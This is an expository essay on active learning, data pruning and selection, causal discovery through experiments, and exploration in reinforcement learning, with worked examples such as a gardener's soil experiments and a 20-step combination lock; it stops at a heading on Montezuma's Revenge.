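Near-duplicates are another problem. If the network is unsure about one frame of a foggy road, it's probably unsure about the next 200 frames too, and a batch of the images it is least sure about may contain all of them. Requesting one label at a time would avoid this, but the learner would have to retrain after every label. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) introduced BADGE, which selects examples that the network is unsure about and that differ from one another. Its experiments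 used batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

Uncertainty scores also favour examples the network can't learn from. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, point out that the examples a network predicts worst are often noisy or not very relevant to the task. Choosing examples by information gain avoids blurred photographs in principle, but only if disagreement between runs is a good measure of what the network has yet to learn.

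Even when the scores work, the labelled data no longer have the same distribution as the pool. This can harm qualities that the score doesn't measure. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) compared random picking with ten selection rules for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. A few rules, including coreset selection and BALD, gave better accuracy on ordinary images than random picking, but random picking gave networks that were significantly harder to attack.

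### Data chosen by one model and used by another

A company that has paid for 10,000 labels will probably want to keep using them after it replaces the model that chose them. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites Burr Settles's 2009 warning that such a dataset might be less useful to a different kind of model. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) with three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine (an older, simpler method) and two kinds of neural network. On each of four datasets, every model started with a random 2.5% of the pool and then selected more texts by uncertainty or by disagreement. They trained each model on its own selection, on the other models' selections and on random samples of the same size, and averaged the results of ten runs.

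Models trained on their own selections beat models trained on random data in 60.9% of the comparisons, but models trained on another model's selections did so in only 37.5%. Some losses were large. On customer reviews, one of the networks reached 74.1% accuracy with a random fifth of the pool, but only 65.2% with a fifth that the other network had selected by committee disagreement.

The results also depended heavily on the dataset. Models that selected their own data won every comparison on a collection of subjective and objective statements, but lost more often than they won on movie reviews. In 75% of cases, at least one selection rule beat random picking, but a developer has to choose a rule before seeing the results. To check whether the chosen rule works, the developer would need a large random sample for comparison, which would use up the labels that active learning was meant to save.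 A rule that works in early rounds also may not work in later ones.

Active learning did better at marking the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. Training on selected data beat training on random data for nearly every combination of models, including when one model was trained on data another had selected. On the larger of two datasets, an older statistical model scored 75.5 with a selected tenth of the pool, 73.8 with a random tenth and 77.6 with a random fifth. By interpolation, it would have needed up to 14.5% of the pool to reach 75.5 with random data, so selection saved at most about 30% of the labels. The same calculation gives about 20% for a neural network. These savings are useful but much smaller than the 99.7% in the search for a limit.

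### A stronger baseline

Munjal and colleagues found that much of active learning's published advantage came from comparisons with badly trained networks. Earlier papers' accuracy figures for random selection on CIFAR-10 differed by as much as 13 percentage points under the same conditions. Munjal and colleagues reached 77.3% accuracy with a random fifth of the labels, compared with 68.2% in the paper that introduced VAAL.

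The researchers trained 25 networks for each method, with five random starting sets and five runs on each, because accuracy varied by 1 to 2.5 points from run to run. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels, random picking averaged 80.36% accuracy and the best selection method averaged 80.25%. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels, the averages were 35.72% and 35.59%. No selection method differed significantly from random picking.

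They then added two forms of regularisation, which helps stop a network from memorising its training data. One randomly distorts the training photographs, and the other averages the network's parameters from several points in training. With both, a network trained on a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary network with 40%. Regularisation thus saved at least half the labels, and the differences between selection methods became negligible.

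The choice of training algorithm could also create or remove an advantage. In one test, a second type of network trained on photographs that the first type had selected. With one common training algorithm, VAAL's selection gave 75.7% and random data gave 74.1%. With another, VAAL's selection gave 79.6% and random data gave 80.1%. A developer who saw only the first pair might credit VAAL with an improvement that disappears with a better training algorithm.

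On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, selection did slightly better than random picking. With 15% of the labels and regularisation, VAAL reached 65.2% accuracy and random picking 63.9%. With 25%, coreset selection reached 69.5% and random picking 69.1%. These gaps correspond to label savings of about 13% and 4%, estimated by interpolating between the results for random picking. But Munjal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

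A network can also learn from the unlabelled photographs without choosing any of them. Munjal and colleagues cite a method of this kind that reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the labels. Their own regularised network needed 40% of the labels to reach 89.7%.

### Active learning with pretrained models

Later benchmarks haven't produced a rule that developers can rely on. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly two decades of comparisons that contradict one another about which rule is best and whether any beats random picking. In one of them, random picking beat most rules in 89% of the experiments. In another, which repeated a large earlier benchmark, more than half of the rules showed no significant advantage over random picking. Gonsior and colleagues suspect the contradictions come from differences in set-up, such as the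 batch size and the type of model. They ran about 4.6 million combinations of such settings, though with small models trained from scratch rather than large pretrained ones.

Rauch and colleagues did use large pretrained models, and the best rule still depended on the task. Margin sampling was best in 76% to 94% of cases on the simpler datasets, but rarely on the harder ones, where entropy and BADGE did better. Across all tasks, margin sampling, entropy and BADGE won 62% to 74% of their comparisons with other rules, while coreset selection won only 15%. Better embeddings generally made the classifiers more accurate, and they helped BADGE more than they helped margin sampling.

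Researchers have also tested active learning for training language models on preferences. In this training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge marks the better of two, and training makes that answer more likely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of answers with pairs selected by an active learner. The learner chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then chose the pairs of answers whose ratings, as implied by the model, differed most. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the judges were other models, including some from the GPT-5 family.

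Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, and it made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs little steering and that its own answers are varied enough for a random sample to cover what matters. Using more expensive human judges wouldn't by itself make active selection worthwhile, because it needed about as many judgments as random selection to reach the same result.

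Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained to give harmless answers, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, and its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one of the judges. Its accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs. The effect was much smaller for stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so a different rule or a much larger model might give another result.

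Many practitioners remain unconvinced by active learning. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, found the same three obstacles to its use as a survey from more than 15 years earlier: a complicated set-up, uncertain savings and inadequate tools. Respondents still expected labelled data to matter and active learning to remain relevant.

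Choosing examples is more dependable when the goal is to measure a model rather than to train one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a small language model to decide which test questions to label for a larger one. Neyman allocation divides the questions into groups and samples more heavily from groups where results vary more. Weighting each group by its true size can then correct the bias that selection introduces. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it needed 266 labels instead of 340.

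Finding one excellent example is also easier than learning to classify them all. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a system in which a pretrained language model, without further training, suggests which material to test next. On four datasets, it found the best material after testing less than 30% of the candidates in most settings. Testing in random order would mean testing half of them on average, so choosing saved at least 40% of the tests in those settings. One dataset hadn't appeared in the model's pretraining data, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

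### Selecting data when labels are free

In pretraining, the next word serves as the label, so there are no labelling costs to save. Selection can still save compute if the model learns as much from fewer examples.

Error usually follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the amount of data. If α is 0.1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) argues that much of this data is redundant. If developers could rank the examples well enough and discard the least useful ones, the error might in theory fall exponentially with the number they keep. In experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of house numbers, the error did fall faster than a power law. The researchers also compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and developed one that needs no labels but performs about as well as the best of those that do.

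The theoretical gains are greatest when developers discard most of the data, but existing scoring methods fail there. According to *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), performance drops sharply when methods that score each example separately keep 30% of the data or less, which makes them generally unsuitable for pruning that much and unable to beat the power law.

Discarding examples before training ignores what the model learns along the way. Mindermann and colleagues introduced RHO-LOSS, which instead chooses examples throughout training. It first trains a small model on data set aside for the purpose. As *Prioritized Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) explains, the method then scores each example by its reducible loss, the main model's loss minus the small model's loss.

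Suppose the main model's loss on a mislabelled photograph is 3.0. The small model can't predict the wrong label either, so its loss is also about 3.0 and the score is about zero. A photograph that the main model has already learned might have a loss of 0.1 under both models, so its score is also zero. If the main model's loss is 2.5 and the small model's is 0.4, the score is 2.1, and the example is worth training on because a model can evidently learn to predict it from other data. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order and reached 2% higher accuracy.

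But a step with selection takes more compute than an ordinary one. Suppose each training batch comes from a candidate batch ten times as large, and scoring an example takes a third as much compute as training on it. Each example the model trains on then takes 1 + 10/3 ≈ 4.3 units of compute instead of 1, so eighteen times fewer steps means about four times less compute, before counting the small model.

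*No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of methods for speeding up language-model training, lists three sources of extra computation in RHO-LOSS: training the small model, running it once over all the data, and scoring the candidates for each batch. Its main comparison counts only the scoring, because a developer can do the first two steps once and reuse the results in many training runs. Someone who trains a single model has to count all three.

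JEST, a method for training on images and text together, selects examples as a group instead of scoring each one separately. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024) reports that models trained with JEST matched one trained on 3 billion random examples after training on 2 billion, 1 billion or 0.67 billion, depending on how many candidates JEST discarded. When it discarded 90%, the final model was up to 6% better than the one trained on random examples. Selecting examples separately while discarding 90% made the model worse.

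The table below adds the compute needed to score every candidate once with the full-size model, again assuming that scoring a candidate takes a third of the compute of training on it. It leaves out the compute used by any other scoring model.

| Candidates discarded | Trained on (billions) | Scored (billions) | Total compute (billions of training examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
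| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Discarding 90% of the candidates cuts the number of training examples by 78%, but the total compute by only about 3%. It also requires more than twice as many examples to choose from. If another model could score the candidates equally well with a tenth of the compute, the total in the last row would fall to about 0.9 billion, a saving of 70%. The saving therefore depends on how much compute the scoring takes, much as *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* found for language models.

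## What experiments can settle that observation cannot

A passive classifier given enough random labels eventually learns what an active one would, so in the previous two sections choosing data could only save labels or compute. For questions about cause and effect, however, even unlimited observations may be consistent with several answers.

### Three explanations for one correlation

A gardener measures the amount of a soil bacterium and the mass of roots in thousands of pots and finds a correlation of 0.6. The bacterium may help roots grow, large roots may feed the bacterium, or moist soil may favour both. Let B, R and M be the amount of bacterium, the root mass and the soil moisture, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that all the random variation is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve.

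| Explanation | Equations | Average R in pots that happen to have B = 2 | Average R if the gardener sets B to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium affects roots | R = 0.6B + noise of variance 0.64 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Roots affect bacterium | B = 0.6R + noise of variance 0.64 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Moisture affects both | B = 0.77M + noise of variance 0.4, and the same for R | 1.2 | 0 |

All three explanations produce the same averages, variances and correlation. For Gaussian variables those numbers determine the whole distribution, so observing a million more pots would not show which explanation is right.

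The gardener can instead sterilise the soil in ten pots and add enough of the bacterium to make B equal 2. This overrides whatever normally determines B. If the bacterium affects the roots, their average mass should be about 1.2, and otherwise about 0. If the gardener decides that there is an effect when the average is above 0.6, ten pots give the wrong answer less than 3% of the time. In Judea Pearl's notation, which *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) uses, the prediction for R is p(R | B = 2) after observing that B is 2, and p(R | do(B = 2)) after setting B to 2.

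If the roots don't respond to changes in the bacterium, the gardener needs another experiment, such as trimming the roots, to find out whether the roots affect the bacterium or moisture explains the correlation. If she can rule out a common cause, one experiment is enough to show which affects the other, whatever the result.

A passive learner given the results from the ten treated pots can draw the same conclusion without running the experiment, as long as the record includes the fact that somebody set the dose.

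### Graphs with the same observable consequences

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Two graphs are observationally equivalent (or Markov equivalent) if they imply the same independences among the variables. If moisture affects the bacterium and the bacterium affects the roots, for example, then moisture and roots are correlated, but not among pots with equal amounts of the bacterium. The same holds if both arrows are reversed, or if the bacterium affects both moisture and roots, so observed independences can't distinguish these three graphs.

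They can identify a fourth graph, in which moisture and roots both affect the bacterium but have no link with each other. Moisture and roots are then independent overall, but correlated among pots with equal amounts of the bacterium, because a pot with little moisture needs large roots to reach the same amount. Two unlinked causes of a common effect form a collider. *Counting Markov Equivalence Classes for DAG models on Trees* (Radhakrishnan, Solus and Uhler, 2017) gives the general rule that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders.

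Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and by this rule they fall into 11 classes. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie, 2013) counts the classes for up to ten variables and finds that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches about 0.267. The average class therefore contains fewer than four graphs, and classes with a single graph are the most common, so observation can rule out nearly every graph. But if ten variables are all linked to one another, there are no colliders, and 3,628,800 graphs remain, one for each order in which the variables could affect one another.

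### How many experiments identify a graph

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) work out how many experiments it takes to find the right causal graph. An experiment here means randomising one or more variables, which removes the arrows into them, and then checking which variables still depend on each other.

In the garden version of their three-variable example, moisture affects both the bacterium and the roots, and the bacterium also affects the roots. The gardener first randomises the amount of the bacterium. The roots vary with the dose but moisture doesn't, so the bacterium affects the roots. The roots also vary with moisture. Moisture must affect the roots, because if the roots affected moisture, the dose would have changed moisture too. This leaves two of the 25 graphs, one in which moisture affects the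 bacterium and one in which there is no link between them. The experiment can't distinguish them because setting the dose removed any effect of moisture on the bacterium. She then randomises moisture and sees the amount of the bacterium change, which identifies the whole graph.

In general, N − 1 experiments on one variable at a time are enough for N variables. In the worst case, that many are needed, even if the experimenter uses each result to plan the next experiment.

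Randomising several variables at once, independently of each other, requires far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. With eight variables, numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, one experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and two more do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises only one of the pair and shows whether it directly affects the other. If it doesn't, either the effect runs the other way or there is no direct link, and a final round of observation without randomising distinguishes these two cases. This takes four rounds instead of seven, and 1,000 variables need ten instead of 999. For N variables, the number of rounds is log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, which is also the minimum in the worst case. If at most four of sixteen variables can be randomised at once, the number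 is seven, compared with five without the restriction and fifteen for one variable at a time.

The gardener could write down this whole schedule before the first experiment, because no round depends on the result of an earlier one. In the worst case, then, identifying a graph takes experiments but not an active learner. In easier cases, earlier results can save work. For example, if the gardener's records showed a link between moisture and the bacterium, she could skip the second experiment. But if she had started by randomising root mass, neither of the other variables would have responded, and she would still need an experiment to find the direction of the link between them.

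These are counts of experiments, not of pots. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment has enough data to reveal every dependence, and that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples. They conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂(N) on several at once, are always enough for graphs with hidden common causes.

### When observation is enough

Observation can also reveal which of two variables causes the other if their relationship has the right form. Suppose B is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and R equals B plus noise that is also spread evenly between −1 and 1. The noise in R has the same spread whatever the value of B. But when R is 2, B must be 1, and when R is 0, B can be anywhere from −1 to 1. An explanation in which R affects B would therefore need noise that depends on R. If we assume that the noise is independent of the cause,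 only B affecting R fits.

*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) proves that enough observations identify the entire causal graph, including the strength of every effect, if the effects are linear, the graph has no loops, and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. Peters and colleagues extend this result to most non-linear effects with independent added noise, even when the noise is Gaussian. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) says that identifying the graph requires either non-linear effects or non-Gaussian noise, and normally no hidden common causes.

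Real data may not meet these conditions. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij and Peters, 2014) tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables from fields including meteorology, medicine and engineering. Some methods could tell cause from effect, but 100 pairs were too few for statistically significant conclusions. The gardener set the dose for the ten treated pots, so that experiment requires no assumption about hidden causes.

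### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

A learner can learn from the results of past experiments without learning to run new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn to run its own experiments by training on a fixed record of an expert's experiments.

Each episode used a new graph of five variables, A to E, with new effect strengths and noise. In the first phase, the expert, a computer program, set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, so it worked out the best intervention from its results and carried it out. The network trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to predict the expert's next action. It took no actions of its own during training.

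In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D or on a path through D. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so its design did not build in the assumption that D could affect E just as A could affect B. A network that had only memorised which variables influenced E in training would never have used D.

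At test time the network could intervene. It ran the experiments, found the link from D to E and used it, with rewards close to the best possible. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler rules:

- repeating the intervention that had given the highest value of the target variable
- repeating the one that had changed the target most, with the sign reversed if the change was negative
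- choosing by the overall correlation with the target
- choosing by the correlation after controlling for all other variables

The network matched the expert's choices significantly more closely than it matched any of these rules.

The expert always experimented in a fixed order, so the network needed only to copy a routine in the first phase. A second version had ten variables. In each episode a cue marked the five that were relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. At test time the cue marked combinations of variables that had never been relevant together in training, and some of the causal links among them were also new. The network soon learned to test only the relevant variables, once each, and then used the results to reach its goal. The cue still determined the experiments, so the test doesn't show that a passive learner can work out for itself which experiment to run after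 an unexpected result.

Lampinen and colleagues also used a visual game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player gets a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature. During three practice trials, the player can change an object to make it unique in, say, shape, and pick it up to see whether it earns the reward. In the final trial, the player can't change anything and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature.

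In this game the networks also learned to predict short explanations, such as that shape was what mattered and that this object was the only square one. Networks trained without the explanations learned and generalised less well. In another test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three features, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

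The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. After reading four examples, it played a text version of the game by choosing from a list of actions. Only two of the three features ever mattered in the examples, but the test depended on the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model can do with a good prompt rather than what it does by default.

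Lampinen and colleagues point out that web text is not purely observational, because it includes scientific articles and accounts of people debugging programs. They still expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies than models trained only passively. Their own networks had to intervene at test time, because observing a new graph was not enough. The graphs were small and had no loops, and the training data contained an unlimited supply of an expert's experiments.

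### Language models as experimenters

According to *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (2025), it was still largely an open question in March 2025 whether language models could help design causal experiments. Several benchmarks have tested this since.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models four objects and a machine that some of the objects could switch on. Under the "any" rule, one of those objects was enough, and under the "all" rule, they all had to be on the machine together. The task was to work out which objects mattered and which rule applied. Some people chose their own tests, and each of the others watched a recording of one chooser's tests. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the choosers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Both groups saw the same evidence,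 so the choosers' advantage must come from how people process evidence they asked for. A standard training algorithm has no such advantage, because it treats a record the same way whoever chose the tests.

All the models chose their own tests. Under the "all" rule, GPT-5 got both the objects and the rule right in 22 of 24 trials, while 34 of the 51 people who chose their tests got both right. Weaker models did much worse, and one DeepSeek model got both right in only 1 of 24 trials. But with four objects, there are only 32 combinations of objects and rule to consider.

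On larger problems, models can predict well without knowing the causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models study the properties of imaginary crystals and then predict the frequency of a new one. With six variables and observation alone, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the causal graph. When it could also intervene, its graph score rose to 0.80 while its accuracy fell to 80%. A model can predict the frequency without knowing the direction of every arrow in the graph, because nobody intervenes on the new crystal. Models also stopped too soon, leaving about half of their allowed interventions unused. Telling one model to check its hypothesis against its own data raised its accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%.

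In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate designing experiments from interpreting them. Models had to find which variables directly affect an outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received the results of experiments that varied one candidate and held the rest fixed, but in only 9 when the other variables had been free to change. Across 13 models that mostly had to collect their own evidence, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to inadequate evidence rather than to misreading it. That figure may be somewhat too high, because their scoring counts a candidate as untested if the model assessed it from observational data alone.

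With a budget 125 times larger, the model's share of correct answers rose from 17% to 78%, but it still ran almost no controlled experiments. Three other models did run them when given a written five-step procedure, and their accuracy reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. A simple statistical program that looked for correlations and then ran one controlled experiment per candidate cause found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget.

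The best models do worse on messier systems. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 15 experiments to find out why the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, has fallen, with about 25 controls to adjust. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault in 43% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the right direction in nearly 90% of cases but tried a working repair in only about half. In the other cases, their attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6% of systems with two independent faults.

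If we count only repairs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 53% of cases. With the same number of experiments, a fixed script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded in about 51%.

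## Exploration: reaching situations that no fixed dataset contains

The gardener in the last section could set the dose in a pot whenever she liked, but an agent can usually test an action only in the situation it is in. It may need a long series of correct actions to reach the situation it has to learn about. Exploration means taking actions to gain information rather than immediate reward.

### The combination lock

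Suppose an agent has to open a lock with 20 steps and two buttons. At each step, one button leads to the next step and the other to a dead end, where the agent has to start again. The agent can see which step it is at and whether it has hit a dead end. It gets a reward only when it presses the 20th correct button.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the 20-step lock once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. An agent that remembers which presses were wrong needs at most 21 attempts. It repeats the presses it knows are correct, tries either button at the first unfamiliar step, and uses the other one on the next attempt if that was wrong. It makes at most one mistake per step, so it fails at most 20 times, and 10 times on average.

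This advantage depends on how the lock works. If the agent found out only after 20 presses whether the whole sequence was right, it could do no better than trying the sequences one by one, which would take about 524,000 attempts on average. If a wrong button did nothing, random pressing would open the lock after about 40 presses. Careful exploration helps most when mistakes undo earlier progress and the agent can see where it went wrong.

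A passive learner trained on a record of random attempts is hardly better off than the random agent. Half of the attempts end at the first step and a quarter at the second, so a record of 1,000 attempts contains on average about one that gets past the tenth step. The record would need about 1.6 million attempts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one that reaches the last step. But a passive learner trained on the careful agent's 21 attempts also learns the whole combination.

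### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

The careful agent acts as if an untried button might always be the right one. Researchers call the general rule optimism in the face of uncertainty: until an agent has tested an action enough, it assumes the best about it. R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, works as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state (situation).
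2. If it has tried an action fewer than m times in a state, it assumes that the action brings the highest possible reward from then on.
3. For all other actions, it uses the average rewards and outcomes it has observed.
4. It calculates the best policy for this partly imaginary world and follows it.

If the policy is as good as the agent estimates, the agent gets close to the best possible reward. If not, the policy will fairly soon lead it to an action it has not tested enough, and the count for that action goes up. With S states and A actions there are only S × A counts to fill, so the agent can't keep following a poor policy for long. On the lock, each button always has the same effect, so m can be 1, and R-max then needs at most 21 attempts.

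The E³ algorithm, which Kearns and Singh published in the same year, explicitly chooses between exploring and exploiting what it has learned. It calculates whether it can already do well in the states it has tested, and if it can't, it plans a way out of them. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes E³ as a canonical early example of separating exploration from exploitation.

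Other algorithms use confidence bounds instead of a threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that in small problems, an agent can express its uncertainty as confidence intervals, which are related to how often it has tried each action. An optimistic agent ranks actions by the top of the interval, for example the average reward plus 1/√n after n tests. Suppose one action has averaged 0.5 in 4 tests and another 0.6 in 100 tests. Their scores are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent tests the first action again despite its lower average. If that action is worse, its score soon falls below the other's.

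For algorithms of this kind, theorists have proved that the number of steps on which the agent falls more than ε short of the best achievable reward grows only polynomially with the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps it plans ahead and 1/ε. The proofs assume that S and A are finite, that the agent can tell which state it is in, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They don't rule out irreversible mistakes, such as a robot falling down a staircase, because an optimistic agent assumes the best about an action until it has tried it.

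A polynomial in S can also be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no features are enough to produce more than a billion states. According to *RLeXplore* (2024), methods that count visits perform near-optimally in finite state spaces but do not scale well to high-dimensional ones, such as the images on a screen.

### Lower bounds for learning from a fixed record

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many episodes a record must contain before offline reinforcement learning can find a good policy from it. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a data-collecting policy that someone picks in advance without knowing the environment. This policy gives each action a fixed probability in each state, and results don't change it. In the worst case, the learner then needs at least on the order of

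A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes,

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The hard cases are versions of the combination lock. Our lock has 21 states including the dead end, so the bound is about 2²⁰, or a million episodes, multiplied by 1/ε² if the rewards are noisy. Pressing buttons at random is the best way to collect the data, because a policy that favours one button at some step does worse on the locks where that button is wrong. If either the number of states or the number of steps is small, the record can be of manageable size.

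Even if the policy that collects the data is within 2ε of the best one, finding a policy within ε of the best can still take exponentially many episodes. Suppose a player can either take a sure reward of 0.9 or try to open a combination lock for a reward of 1. A player who nearly always takes the 0.9 is close to optimal, but the record of those games contains almost no information about the combination.

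If the data collector can start from any state, however, it needs only 40 trials to test each button once at each of the 20 steps, and all of them can be planned in advance. Xiao and colleagues show that fixed sampling of this kind needs only polynomially many samples in general, though they consider it realistic only with a simulator. The lock is therefore hard for a passive learner because the data collector has to reach a step before testing it.

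Larger problems have too many states to test individually, so learners usually describe each state and action by a list of d features. The simplest assumption is that an action's value, meaning the expected total reward after taking it, is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then has to find only d weights, and in supervised learning a number of examples polynomial in d would be enough.

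*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that, for every policy, the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, and that the data cover all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, with d features and H steps, estimating the value of a given policy with reasonable accuracy can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples. For 10 features and 20 steps, this is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The estimate at each step depends on the estimate for the next, so errors can multiply.

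The theorem covers evaluating a policy, but Wang and colleagues extend it to finding a good one by adding a first choice between a sure reward and the hard problem. An offline learner can avoid the difficulty if its data come from a policy close to the one it is evaluating, or if the features meet much stronger conditions.

The hard cases in this proof have few states, so a dataset that tested every action in every state would solve them. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether the best possible fixed dataset is always good enough. Someone who knows the class of problems, but not which one the learner faces, chooses the data. For each action tested in a state, the learner gets the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. The optimal policy's action values are a weighted sum of known features. There is no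 fixed limit on the number of steps, but a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Even with this help, the number of tests a fixed dataset needs grows roughly as (1/(1−γ))^d. With γ = 0.99 and 12 features, Zanette's bound is above 600,000 tests, while a learner that picks each test after seeing earlier results needs 12.

The reward, if there is one, lies in a tiny region of a large space of possible actions. Testing an action outside that region earns no reward, but the probability of moving to another state depends on how closely the action points towards the region. A learner can therefore work out the direction from eleven tests and use a twelfth to check for the reward. A fixed dataset would need a test in every place where the reward might be.

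This is better evidence for choosing data step by step than the lock is, because here the passive learner still fails even when it can choose its starting points freely. However, the environment is artificial. If the number of steps is fixed at H and the feedback is just as exact, dH tests planned in advance are enough, and adapting them along the way helps little or not at all.

### Coverage and pessimism

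These theorems describe worst cases, and in practice the recorded data often comes from a skilled player. A player who presses the correct button on our lock 90% of the time opens it in 12% of attempts, so a record of 24 attempts has a 95% chance of including a success that a passive learner can copy. The careful agent needs about the same number of attempts, but the passive learner doesn't have to make any itself.

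This record differs from the random one in coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a good policy would encounter. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) notes that existing bounds for offline learning depend on coverage. One bound that Xiao and colleagues cite is proportional to H³/(pε²), where p is the data-collecting policy's smallest probability of reaching any state and action. Other bounds require the data to cover only what the best policy would do. Along the correct path through the lock, the smallest probability of reaching any state and action is 0.12 for the skilled player and about one in a million for the random one.

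An offline learner can benefit from this narrower kind of coverage by being pessimistic. It ranks actions by the lower end of the confidence interval, for example the average reward minus 1/√n, where n is the number of tests. An action that has averaged 0.8 in 4 tests scores 0.3, and one that has averaged 0.6 in 100 tests scores 0.5, so the learner picks the second. An offline learner does better to avoid actions with little evidence behind them because it can't try an overrated action and correct the estimate, as an optimistic agent soon would.

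Pessimism can't make up for missing data. Xiao and colleagues do not expect it to do much better than simple averages in the worst case. They also point out that offline methods' promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they call unrealistic. Such data is unrealistic for a new environment that nobody has mastered, but reasonable to expect for driving or chess, where people have been producing skilled records for decades.

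Hybrid methods start from a record and then let the agent collect its own data. The agent uses the record to reach places it would rarely reach alone, and its own attempts supply the data the record lacks. If a record covers the first 15 steps of the lock, a careful agent finds the other five in at most six attempts, and even random pressing takes only about 32.

### Montezuma's Revenge

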